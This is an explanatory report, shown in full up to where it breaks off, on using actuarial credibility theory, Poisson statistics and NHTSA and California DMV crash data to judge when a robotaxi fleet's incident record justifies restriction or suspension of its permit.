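# Deciding When an AI System's Incident Record Justifies Suspension: A Method from Credibility Theory

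## What a regulator must decide, and what an incident record can tell it

Credibility theory is the branch of actuarial mathematics that insurers use to set a price when a customer's own claims history is too short to rely on alone. It combines that history with the history of similar customers, and gives the customer's own history more weight the longer it is. Regulators who license AI systems often face the same shortage of data. For example, a self-driving taxi service may have had a handful of crashes since it received its permit, and the regulator must decide whether to suspend it. The crashes may mean that the system is dangerous, or they may be bad luck that even an acceptably safe system occasionally has.

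Autonomous vehicles are the clearest case, because they need permits, drive a measurable distance and have crashes that companies must report. California, where much of the American testing takes place, rewrote its suspension rules in April 2026. Those rules show what a regulator may do and on what grounds. How many incidents justify suspension is a separate question, and answering it requires first considering how much the number of incidents could vary by chance.

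### Rates, chance and the two errors

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. For vehicles, exposure usually means miles or trips; for a software agent, it could mean tasks. A regulator can learn almost nothing from a count without exposure, since four crashes in one million miles is a much worse record than four in forty million. Even when the regulator knows the exposure, it has only an observed rate. It needs the true rate, which is the average if the same system kept operating in the same conditions for a very long time.

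Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a regulator will tolerate two crashes of some defined kind per million miles. A system with exactly that true rate drives one million miles. Its expected count is two, yet it will record exactly two crashes only about 27 percent of the time. If incidents happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the count follows what statisticians call the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k incidents is then

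P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

where m is the expected count (the true rate times the exposure), e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Here are the results for the tolerable system and for one that is twice as dangerous.

| Crashes in one million miles | Tolerable system (2 expected) | Dangerous system (4 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 7.3% |
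| 2 | 27.1% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21.5% |

The tolerable system has a 14 percent chance of four or more crashes, at least double its expected count, so a regulator that watches many companies will regularly see alarming records. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, reports that 36 companies held California permits to test with a driver. If all 36 had the tolerable rate and had each driven a million miles, about five would have four or more crashes, and there would be a nearly even chance of at least one having six or more. Someone who read only the worst record would wrongly conclude that the company was dangerous.

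Real incident counts can vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, because incidents are not always independent. The California State Assembly paper also records that Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. These stops had a single cause, so using the Poisson formula as if they were 1,593 separate pieces of evidence would give a badly misleading result.

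A regulator can suspend a tolerable system or leave a dangerous one in use. With a fixed amount of data, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. If the regulator in the example suspends at four crashes, it wrongly suspends the tolerable system 14 percent of the time and misses the dangerous one 43 percent of the time. If it waits for six, wrongful suspensions fall below 2 percent, but it misses the dangerous system 79 percent of the time. No threshold keeps both error rates low after only a million miles. After ten million miles, the expected number of crashes is 20 for the tolerable system and 40 for the dangerous one, and a rule that suspends at 30 wrongly suspends the tolerable system about 2 percent of the time and misses the dangerous one about 4 percent of the time. However, the public bears the risk while the extra nine million miles accumulate.

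Wrongly suspending a self-driving system can cause injuries as well as commercial loss. Some of its passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and if the system was safer than those drivers, more people will be injured. That risk is a reason to accept fewer wrongful suspensions than if the only loss were commercial.

In the table, four crashes are about 2.2 times as probable from the dangerous system as from the tolerable one, but this ratio alone does not show that a system with four crashes is probably dangerous. If one system in ten is dangerous, four crashes raise the probability that this one is dangerous from 10 percent to only about 19 percent. If half are dangerous, the probability rises from 50 to 68 percent. How a regulator should interpret a thin record therefore depends heavily on what it knows about comparable systems. Those systems form the reference class, the group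 whose records supplement the system's own.

A reference class differs from a benchmark, which is the standard the regulator holds the system to. For a robotaxi fleet, the reference class might be other robotaxi fleets, while the benchmark might be the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets. A fleet can have the highest crash rate in its class and still beat the benchmark. Confusing the two leads a regulator to punish or excuse a company based on how safe its competitors are.

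### What California's regulator can do

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits companies need to test autonomous vehicles and deploy them commercially. Before April 2026, its two formal sanctions were suspension, which halts a permit until the company meets certain conditions, and revocation, which ends it. When DMV wanted a milder measure against the robotaxi company Cruise in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet.

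California DMV's new regulations of 28 April 2026 added options between suspending a company and doing nothing. Under section 228.22 of the deployment rules, which appear in DMV's *Order to Adopt*, DMV may cut the number of vehicles a company runs each day in a given area, shorten the hours of operation, or require a test driver or support person in the car. It may also shrink the operational design domain, meaning the places, road types and weather in which the vehicles may drive themselves. The list is open-ended. These options matter a good deal to a regulator with little data, because an agency that can only suspend or do nothing has to act as if it were certain one way or the other, and a record like four crashes in a million miles doesn't justify that certainty.

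Section 228.24 has two lists of grounds for restricting, suspending or revoking a permit. DMV must give 30 days' written notice before acting on the ten grounds in one list, but it can act immediately on the nine in the other. Most of the grounds have no direct connection with how often the vehicles crash. For example, DMV can act because a company let its insurance lapse, ignored a request for information, misrepresented safety information or deployed functions that it had not disclosed, or because the driving system is under an open federal recall. In such cases, DMV has to establish only a single instance.

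The incident record is relevant mainly to two grounds. One, on the 30-day list, is any other good cause to find an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The other, on the immediate list, is a finding that deployment poses an "imminent hazard".

As lawyers at Covington point out on Inside Global Tech, the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves DMV wide discretion. The clause is also poorly drafted, because it belongs to the rules on deployment but refers to the conduct of "autonomous vehicle testing". A company with a deployment permit might well argue that the clause does not apply to it.

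DMV applies the same phrase when it decides whether to grant a deployment permit, but the record is of little help at that stage. According to Covington's lawyers, a light-duty vehicle must complete at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial deployment. A system with a true rate of 30 incidents per million miles, fifteen times the tolerable rate in the example above, would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100,000 miles without an incident. DMV therefore relies at this stage on a "safety case", the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. By the time DMV considers suspension, the fleet has usually driven much further, and DMV can begin to test that argument against the record.

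Section 227.02 of the companion rules on testing (California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7) defines "imminent hazard" as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury, or of making one worse, unless DMV restricts or stops operations "before an investigation of the risk can be completed". California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that the department wanted to clarify which incidents call for faster action, and that the definition matches US Department of Transportation thresholds.

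This test covers only the time an investigation would take. If it is read purely as a probability, a safer fleet can count as the greater hazard simply because it is bigger. Suppose a large fleet causes 0.02 severe injuries per million miles and will drive five million miles during a month's investigation. The chance of at least one severe injury in that month is about 10 percent. For a small fleet with a rate twenty times as high that drives only 50,000 miles, the chance is about 2 percent. The words "operating condition" probably rule out this reading, since they suggest an identifiable fault in the vehicles or in the way the company runs them. But a run of crashes with no known cause would then fit the definition poorly, and DMV would more naturally treat it as a question of unreasonable risk, with 30 days' notice.

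California's earlier rule tied suspension more directly to the incident record. The marked-up regulations from California DMV show that the department could previously suspend at once if it determined, "based upon the performance of the vehicles", that they were not safe for the public's operation. DMV replaced that ground with "imminent hazard". Hawaii's rule for testing permits, Haw. Code R.'s *Permit suspension* (2022), still has nearly the old California wording. It allows immediate suspension based on the vehicles' performance, and adds "including the reportable crash history". An official in Hawaii can therefore cite the crash count itself as a ground, while one in California has to argue from the count that there is a risk or a hazard.

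### Hearings, and the missing number

The two Californian lists also differ in who bears the risk of a mistake while an order is being contested. On the 30-day list, a company that asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order gets one before the order takes effect, and DMV must postpone the order if it has not decided by then. A dangerous system may therefore stay on the road in the meantime. If the order is immediate, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, and DMV must hold it within 21 days of the written request. The order stays in force during that time, so a company that was merely unlucky can lose three weeks of operation before anyone hears its case. The hearing officer is the director of DMV or a member of the department's staff.

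Under the old rules, the manufacturer had to "show cause" at that hearing why the suspension should not continue. In 2026 the DMV deleted the sentence that required this, and the same section does not say who now carries the burden of proof. When the record contains only three or four incidents, the outcome may depend on who carries the burden, because neither side can prove much from so few.

During the public consultation, Waymo asked the California DMV to base every finding of imminent hazard on "data or evidence", to hold hearings within 10 to 15 days, and to decide within five days afterwards, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final text keeps the 21-day limit, and its imminent-hazard ground does not include the evidence requirement.

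Neither California's nor Hawaii's grounds for suspension include a numerical threshold. California's regulations do set numbers for other things, such as test mileages, deadlines and how sharply a test vehicle must brake before the company has to report it. But they do not specify an incident rate that would put a permit at risk of suspension, or how sure DMV must be that a company has exceeded such a rate.

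A fixed count would ignore exposure, and it would treat a scraped bumper like a broken leg unless the rule graded severity. It would also give companies a reason to argue about what counts as a crash. DMV also has a reason to distrust statistics. When Waymo proposed a reporting system that would compare each company's collisions with a human benchmark, DMV called the idea "compelling" but declined it because new and small manufacturers "cannot produce statistically significant collision datasets" and the comparison would favour large fleets.

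The DMV was deciding what companies should report, not when to suspend them, but the objection applies at least as strongly to suspension. It is correct that a small fleet's record will rarely reach statistical significance on its own, even when the fleet is dangerous, but this does not mean that the record is worthless or that the regulator should fall back on unaided judgement. In the example above, four crashes raised the probability of danger from 10 to 19 percent. An official who reasons without numbers may easily treat this modest shift as proof or as nothing. Discretion is also bad for companies, because they cannot tell in advance what record would put their permits at risk.

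A regulator could keep its discretion but use a calculation to guide it. It would first define what counts as an incident and measure the exposure over which incidents were counted. It would then blend the system's own incident rate with that of a suitable reference class, using a credibility weight that gives the system's own record more influence as exposure grows. Where a software update has changed the system, it would give older data less weight. After allowing for severity and for harms too rare to have appeared yet, it would compare the result with the highest rate it is willing to tolerate, and act once the probability that the true rate exceeds that limit passes a level fixed in advance. It would choose between restriction, suspension and revocation based on how far the estimate lies above the limit and how certain the estimate is. This method is a proposal built from established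 parts. Insurers routinely use credibility weighting, and actuarial researchers have applied it to pricing insurance for autonomous vehicles, but no regulator is known to decide suspensions this way.

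## Counting incidents and measuring exposure

In the United States, most public counts of crashes involving automated vehicles come from reports made under the Standing General Order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, issued the order in 2021 to get early warning of defects. It requires the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, currently 106, to report certain crashes. A regulator considering suspension needs an incident rate, which NHTSA did not design the order to supply.

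### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers both driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human at the wheel, and automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving. Robotaxis use automated driving systems, which have stricter reporting rules.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes or swerves and allegedly contributes to a collision between two other road users. The crash is reportable only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by handing control to a human at the last moment.

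A company must report a crash within five days if someone was killed or sent to hospital, an air bag went off, a vehicle was towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. It must report a less serious crash by the middle of the following month if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000. Otherwise, it must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

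Until the third amendment introduced the $1,000 rule on 16 June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The rule mainly removes minor crashes in which someone else hit the automated vehicle. NHTSA argues in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, that "fender bender" reports seldom help its investigators.

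Crash rates from before and after the amendment are not directly comparable. A fleet whose reported crashes fell in the summer of 2025 may have become safer, or its operator may only have stopped reporting scrapes. A regulator should not calculate a single rate across that date unless the older reports are detailed enough for it to remove the crashes that would no longer qualify. The amendment also abolished the monthly report that companies filed when they had no crashes. A month without reports can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

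NHTSA received 14 comments on renewing the order in 2026. Many asked for changes, but NHTSA kept the order as it was. The reporting requirement runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies must send their crash reports to the California DMV in the federal format even if NHTSA drops its own requirement.

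### From reports to a count

Each row in NHTSA's public file is a report, and one crash may have several. A company that learns something new files an updated version, and two companies may both report the same crash if they know different things about it. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same incident. On its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency warns that this identifier can be missing or wrong when a company leaves out or mistypes a field such as the vehicle identification number.

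*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) uses the file to show how an insurer might price robotaxi cover. Jang kept the reports from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, in which the automated system's status was "Verified Engaged", and then kept only the latest version for each incident. Jang then matched each crash to a metropolitan area and excluded cities with few crashes or no reliable mileage. That left 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026: 254 in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin.

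A company facing suspension could contest any of these choices, and some of them could also work in its favour. The order's definition of "engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch the system on, but the "Verified Engaged" filter drops every crash whose status is still uncertain. Dropping those crashes may do little harm in a pricing study, but in a suspension case it would let a company lower its count by being slow to verify. It would be safer to calculate the rate with and without the unverified reports, and to investigate them individually if the difference would change the decision. The regulator should also check NHTSA's files for other system types, because companies have sometimes labelled driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and NHTSA keeps reports that do not identify the system type in a separate file.

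NHTSA's forecasts cannot replace a count of actual incidents. For its paperwork budget, the agency expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, but according to the California State Assembly paper of June 2026, companies had reported 927 in the previous 12 months.

### How much the definition matters

Under the order, a crash counts regardless of fault, even if a drunk driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light and wrecks its bumper. Insurers record a liability claim only when somebody seeks compensation from the operator. Jang compares the crash file with an earlier study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), which found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles.

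| What counts as an incident | Count | Million miles | Rate per million miles | Chance error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reportable under the federal order | 648 | 116 | 5.59 | ±4% |
| Liability claim of either kind | 11 | 25.3 | 0.43 | ±30% |
| Bodily-injury claim | 2 | 25.3 | 0.08 | ±71% |

The last column is one standard error, which for independent incidents is 1 divided by the square root of the count. Jang's text gives the first rate as about 5.4, and the reason for the difference is unclear. On either figure, Waymo had roughly thirteen times as many reportable crashes per mile as liability claims. This ratio doesn't show that Waymo was to blame for one crash in thirteen, because the two records cover different years and different software, and many people with a dented car never make a claim.

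A broad definition of an incident quickly produces a large count, which reduces the effect of chance, but most of the incidents are minor or someone else's fault. Narrowing the definition brings the count closer to the harm a regulator cares about, but leaves so few incidents that the rate is barely measurable. For example, two bodily-injury claims in 25 million miles are compatible with a true rate three times the observed one.

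A regulator does better to keep crashes caused by other drivers in the count and record fault separately, because a crash can be legally someone else's fault and still reveal a defect. The California State Assembly paper cites research which found that 58 percent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, for which the driver behind is typically at fault under the law. Yet NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and that other drivers ran into them, and it closed the case in August 2024 only after Cruise had issued a software recall. If NHTSA had excluded crashes that were legally the other driver's fault, it would have discarded this evidence. Keeping such crashes in the count also lets a regulator see whether a fleet has more of them than comparable fleets do.

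The tolerable rate has to use the same definition of an incident as the incident count. If a regulator derived a limit from insurance claims and then applied it to reportable crashes, almost any fleet would exceed it.

### Harm without a collision

A robotaxi scraping a bollard belongs in the federal crash file, but one stopping in front of a fire engine does not, even though it may do more harm. NHTSA learns about blocked emergency vehicles from other sources, such as complaints and news reports. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the agency's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference. Two months earlier, NHTSA had declined to collect reports of near-misses, saying they would add to companies' workload.

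California's DMV used to collect "disengagement" reports, which recorded each time the automation shut itself off or a test driver took over for safety. The 2026 regulations replaced them with reports on immobilizations, system failures and hard braking.

An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, either on the spot or remotely. The company must state how long the vehicle stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at the same time. The count still depends on the wording of the definition. According to the California State Assembly paper, the Waymo cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut eventually completed their trips and returned to the depot, so many of their 1,593 stops might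 not qualify. But the definition would apparently include a car that activists had disabled by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, as happened in 2023, even though nothing in the car had failed.

A system-failure report is required when a malfunction stops the automation from driving reliably and a test driver takes over. As the Assembly paper describes it, this requirement applies only when there is a test driver, so it probably provides little information about fleets without them.

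A hard-braking report is required when a vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Only companies with testing permits have to file these reports regularly. So if a commercially deployed robotaxi brakes for no reason, as Cruise's did, and the car behind hits it lightly, the event may be missing from California's braking reports and, if the damage is under $1,000, from the federal file too.

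Such events happen more often than crashes, so a regulator can estimate their rate sooner, but the rate is harder to interpret. A car may brake hard to avoid hitting a child, so a fleet with many hard stops could be braking needlessly or avoiding collisions. Until someone has shown that a type of event predicts injuries, a high rate is a reason to question the company but a poor basis for suspending it. Blocking an ambulance, however, is itself a harm, so a regulator can reasonably set a tolerable rate for it.

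California has also added a new source of incident data. Police officers may now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer flagged a danger of injury. Each notice is useful as a description of something that went wrong. But the number of notices will vary with the number of officers on the street, so notices per mile would not reliably measure safety.

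### When many vehicles fail at once

If a power cut strands 30 robotaxis, a regulator could record one incident or 30. The choice greatly affects how much of the variation in the record is due to chance.

Suppose that separate events occur independently, m of them a year on average, and that each involves some number of vehicles, X. The number of vehicles affected in a year then has

mean = m × (average of X)

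variance = m × (average of X²)

If every event involves one vehicle, the mean and the variance are equal, as in the Poisson distribution. Because X is squared in the second line, a few large events can dominate the variance while adding much less to the mean.

A hypothetical fleet averages 19 single-vehicle breakdowns a year and one mass failure that strands 30 vehicles. The expected number of stranded vehicles per year is 19 + 30 = 49. The variance is 19 × 1² + 1 × 30² = 919, so the standard deviation is about 30. An analyst who assumed the 49 strandings were independent would calculate a standard deviation of 7.

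This fleet's yearly incident total would vary widely even if its safety never changed. In about 37 percent of years, it would have no mass failure and a total near 19. In another 37 percent, it would have one mass failure and a total near 49. In the remaining 26 percent, it would have at least two and a total of 79 or more. An analyst using the Poisson formula would find that 79 is more than four standard deviations above the average and conclude that the fleet had become much more dangerous.

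If the regulator counts events instead, the mean and the variance are both 20, and an extra mass failure adds only one to the year's total. The standard deviation is then 22 percent of the mean, compared with 62 percent when the regulator counts vehicles. A vehicle count averaging 49 therefore measures this fleet's rate only about as precisely as a count averaging 2.6 independent incidents would. Counting vehicles raises what credibility theory calls the process variance, so the company's own record should get less weight.

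Counting events is therefore the better basis for a rate. But an event count doesn't distinguish 30 blocked streets from one, so the record should also include the number of vehicles as a measure of severity. Similarly, insurers usually treat a hailstorm that damages hundreds of cars as one catastrophe, separate from everyday claims.

Vehicles belong in the same event when something that happened at a particular time, such as a power cut or a server failure, stopped them together. Ten crashes over ten months caused by one flaw in how the software handles left turns should be counted separately, though a company might argue that they were one incident because it will want to group as much as possible. Every car carries the flaw all the time, so it is part of the fleet's true rate, which the regulator is trying to measure. Each left turn was a fresh chance for a crash, and one crash did not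 make the next more likely. A regulator could write this distinction into its rules with a limit on time and area, for example the same trigger within the same city and the same few hours.

Under this rule, the San Francisco stops would count as one incident. The DMV could still act on them, since a single failure of that size might show that a company has no plan for a blackout, but it would be acting on the facts of one event and would not need an incident rate.

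### Finding the miles

The federal file lists crashes but not mileage, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In its 2026 notice, the agency declined to add a mileage requirement to the order, which it called an "early-warning mechanism" and not a way to compare technologies. The agency can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

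This may change. A planned NHTSA rulemaking, listed in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, would identify metrics to "track safety outcomes" for automated driving systems, and those metrics would presumably require mileage data. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) also describes federal work on rules for how these vehicles behave on the road. California already requires companies with testing or deployment permits to report their total miles.

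Analysts without access to such reports rely on what companies choose to publish. Waymo had reported 170.7 million "rider-only" miles (miles without a human driver) up to December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. From these figures, Jang estimated that Waymo had driven about 116 million miles in the four metropolitan areas during the period that the crash file covers. That period runs to April 2026, so Jang had to extrapolate the mileage after February.

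Jang also tested how much the answer would change if the true mileage were anywhere from 100 to 130 million. The printed results do not match the crash count.

| Million miles | 648 crashes divided by miles | Rate printed in Jang's text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.48 | 6.3 |
| 116 | 5.59 | about 5.4 |
| 130 | 4.98 | 4.8 |

Direct division gives about 5.0 to 6.5 crashes per million miles, whereas Jang reports 4.8 to 6.3. Jang's own table of crash rates lists 5.59, which agrees with the division. All three of the lower figures would be correct for 625 to 630 crashes, so they may come from an earlier version of the data, but the paper does not explain them.

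The discrepancy is only about 3 percent and would rarely affect a decision. The uncertainty about mileage is larger. If the 116 million miles were exact, the 95 percent interval from chance alone, given 648 crashes, would be about 5.2 to 6.0 crashes per million miles. Uncertainty about the mileage widens that range considerably. For a big fleet, the mileage is therefore the weaker part of the calculation, and more crash data will not improve it. A regulator that can demand exact mileage should do so before refining the statistics.

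The estimates for individual cities are even less reliable. Jang divided the 116 million miles according to each city's share of Waymo's total miles through the end of 2025, which is accurate only if the shares stayed constant. Austin was assigned 6.3 percent, or 7.29 million miles, so its crash rate was 10.2 per million miles, the highest of the four cities. But if Waymo's Austin service was growing faster than the rest, its share during these months was higher than its historical share. If the Austin fleet drove 10 million miles, its rate would be 7.4, close to that of Los Angeles. An official who saw only the 10.2 figure might restrict the Austin fleet because of an assumption about mileage.

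### Matching exposure to the hazard

Exposure should include all the driving in which the incident could have happened and nothing else. In Jang's figures, the miles are rider-only, but the filters that Jang lists for the crashes do not exclude cars with a human driver on board. If some of the 648 crashes happened while a safety driver was supervising the system, the numerator includes those crashes but the denominator omits the corresponding miles, so the rate is too high.

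An incident record should separate supervised miles from driverless miles, because a safety driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would have had. If the two were combined, a company could dilute a poor driverless record with supervised testing. In California, for example, permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, of which 4.2 million were driverless.

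Location matters at least as much. Jang estimates that Waymo had 2.9 reportable crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco and 7.2 in Los Angeles. If Waymo moved half of its Phoenix driving to San Francisco and the rate in each city stayed the same, its overall rate would still rise from 5.6 to 6.4. A company could also make its overall record look better by adding miles in an easy city while its performance in a hard one got worse. Regulators can guard against both distortions by calculating the rate for each city first. Where the data allow, they should do the same for road types, since motorways and downtown streets present different hazards.

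The right exposure for harm to passengers is miles driven with passengers aboard. The California State Assembly paper reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million of them with passengers. Dividing passenger injuries by all miles would make the service look almost twice as safe for riders as it was. An empty robotaxi can still hit a pedestrian, so the right exposure for harm to people outside the car is all miles driven.

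For some hazards, miles are a poor measure of exposure. A robotaxi can obstruct an ambulance only when it meets one, so the ideal denominator is the number of encounters with emergency vehicles. Companies could probably extract this number from their sensor records, but the federal file doesn't include it. A regulator that divides by miles would have to remember that a downtown fleet meets many more ambulances per mile than a suburban one.

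Incident counts and exposure also have to cover the same period. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying for its first deployment permit submits the collision reports it sent to NHTSA in the past year, along with its total test miles in the area where it plans to operate. The miles are not limited to that year. If a company has been testing for three years and reports all its miles, dividing one year's collisions by that total would understate its crash rate, perhaps severely. DMV can avoid this if the company breaks down its miles by date.

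### Comparing with human drivers

A regulator that uses human drivers as the benchmark needs their crash rate. Police records leave out many minor crashes, because many people who dent a bumper never call the police. A robotaxi's sensors register such contact, and the company must report it if it meets the federal criteria. Comparing Waymo's 5.6 reportable crashes per million miles with a police-based rate for humans would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is.

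An analyst can narrow the robotaxi count to crashes that would also appear in police records, or raise the human rate to account for unreported crashes. The second approach depends on an uncertain correction. The analyst multiplies the recorded rate by about 1.7 if police learn of 60 percent of human crashes, but by 2.5 if they learn of only 40 percent, which makes the benchmark about 50 percent higher. It is often better to compare outcomes that are hard to miss, such as an air bag going off, because the counts then depend little on who files a report.

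The benchmark must also come from the places where the system operates. Human drivers crash at different rates in San Francisco and in rural California, so a robotaxi that never leaves the city should not be compared with a statewide average. Chen and Shladover (2024) limited their comparison to San Francisco. According to Jang's summary, they compared Uber drivers, supervised autonomous vehicles, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars, so they also kept supervised and driverless operation separate.

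Jang reviews two more comparisons, both from 2024 and both favourable to Waymo. Kusano and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, examined 7.1 million driverless miles and adjusted for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. They found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had, and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims, which avoids much of the reporting problem because claims against robotaxis and human drivers face a similar test. Waymo had 11 claims in their study, which amounted to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the human benchmark. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance.

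Both studies come from interested parties. Waymo researchers wrote the first, and Waymo published the second jointly with the reinsurer Swiss Re. This doesn't prove bias, and the differences are so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of them. But outsiders can check only part of the work, because the crash reports are public but the mileage comes from Waymo. Even an independent analyst such as Jang has to use Waymo's mileage figures. If a company overstated its miles by 10 percent, its crash rate would look 9 percent lower in every study that used those figures.

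The figure for bodily injury also rests on just two claims. A reduction of 92 percent implies that human drivers would have caused about 25 over the same distance. If the human figure is exact, two claims are compatible with a true reduction of about 71 to 99 percent. So a few claims can be enough to show that a fleet is well ahead of the benchmark. But regulators could not tell from two claims whether a fleet close to the limit was above or below it.

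### What companies withhold

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA redacts these from the public file while it considers the request. For privacy, it also removes the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash, leaving the month and year.

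These details are among the most important for deciding on a suspension. Without the version, nobody can tell whether the crashes happened before or after a software update. An analyst who doesn't know the operational design domain can't be sure that the crashes and the miles come from the same kind of driving. The narrative is usually the only place to learn whether the robotaxi braked for no reason or another driver ran a red light. Because the day is missing, five crashes on one stormy night look the same as five spread over a month, so outsiders can't reliably group crashes into events.

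Consumer Reports (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and the Virginia and Texas transport departments were among the commenters who raised concerns about the public data when NHTSA sought to renew the order. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it to share confidential material with third parties, including state governments. A state regulator therefore can't count on getting the unredacted reports from NHTSA when deciding whether the same company's cars may stay on its roads.

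Some information is missing because the company never had it. A company must report a crash once it has notice of it, even if that notice is an unverified allegation, but it doesn't have to investigate further to complete the form. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with good data links to its cars may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. This is mainly a problem with privately owned cars that have driver assistance, but it would also make a robotaxi company that monitored its fleet closely look worse than one that didn't. NHTSA has turned down proposals for independent verification of the reports, partly because checking would delay them. It relies on police reports, the news media and complaints to find crashes that companies left out, and on fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

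When a field is missing, the regulator can work out how much it matters. If 40 crashes have redacted narratives, it can calculate the rate twice, assuming first that the robotaxi contributed to all of them and then that it contributed to none. If both results fall on the same side of the tolerable rate, the redactions do not affect the decision. Otherwise, the DMV can demand the details from the company and may suspend its permit if it does not answer.

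## Weighting a system's own record against that of similar systems

The average rate of the reference class is much steadier than the observed rate of a single system, because it rests on far more driving, but the system in question may be safer or more dangerous than its peers. Credibility theory takes a weighted average of the two figures:

estimate = Z × (observed rate) + (1 − Z) × (class average)

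The credibility weight, Z, lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the regulator judges the system only on its own record, and at 0 the regulator ignores that record.

The running example is a hypothetical reference class of robotaxi fleets whose true rates average 2 incidents per million miles. One of these fleets has 6 incidents in its first million miles. The estimate of its true rate could be anything from 2 to 6, depending on Z.

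According to Venter's survey *Credibility*, actuaries choose Z in one of two ways. Limited-fluctuation credibility keeps chance swings in the estimate within a set bound, while greatest-accuracy credibility minimizes the expected error.

### When a record can stand alone

Limited-fluctuation credibility is the older method. In 1914 the actuary A. H. Mowbray asked how large an employer's payroll had to be before its own accident record gave a dependable price for insuring its workers. The answer depends on how far an accident count is likely to stray from its expected value.

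Suppose the expected number of incidents is n. If incidents follow the Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of the count is √n. For large n the possible counts form a bell curve, and about 90 percent of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of n. An insurer that wants the count to be within 5 percent of n, with 90 percent probability, therefore needs

1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

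A record with at least 1,082 expected incidents gets full weight (Z = 1). Mahler and Dean (2001), in a textbook chapter also called *Credibility*, describe this as a commonly used standard. A robotaxi fleet with 2 incidents per million miles would have to drive 541 million miles to meet it. The 648 Waymo crashes that Jang counted in four cities would be too few.

A smaller record gets partial weight. As a fraction of the true rate, the standard deviation of an observed rate is 1/√n. Multiplying the observed rate by Z multiplies its swings by Z too. To reduce them to the size allowed at 1,082 incidents, the insurer sets Z/√n equal to 1/√1,082. This gives the square-root rule:

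Z = √(n / 1,082)

At the class average, the fleet in the running example would be expected to have 2 incidents in its million miles. Its own record gets a weight of √(2/1,082), or about 4 percent. The 6 incidents it had therefore raise the estimate of its true rate only from 2 to 2.17 per million miles, so the regulator would be treating them as almost no evidence.

Mahler and Dean note that n should ideally be the expected number of incidents, although actuaries often use the observed number instead. A regulator should use the expected number, because using the observed number would make the weight depend on how bad the record was. A fleet with no incidents would then get Z = 0 however far it had driven.

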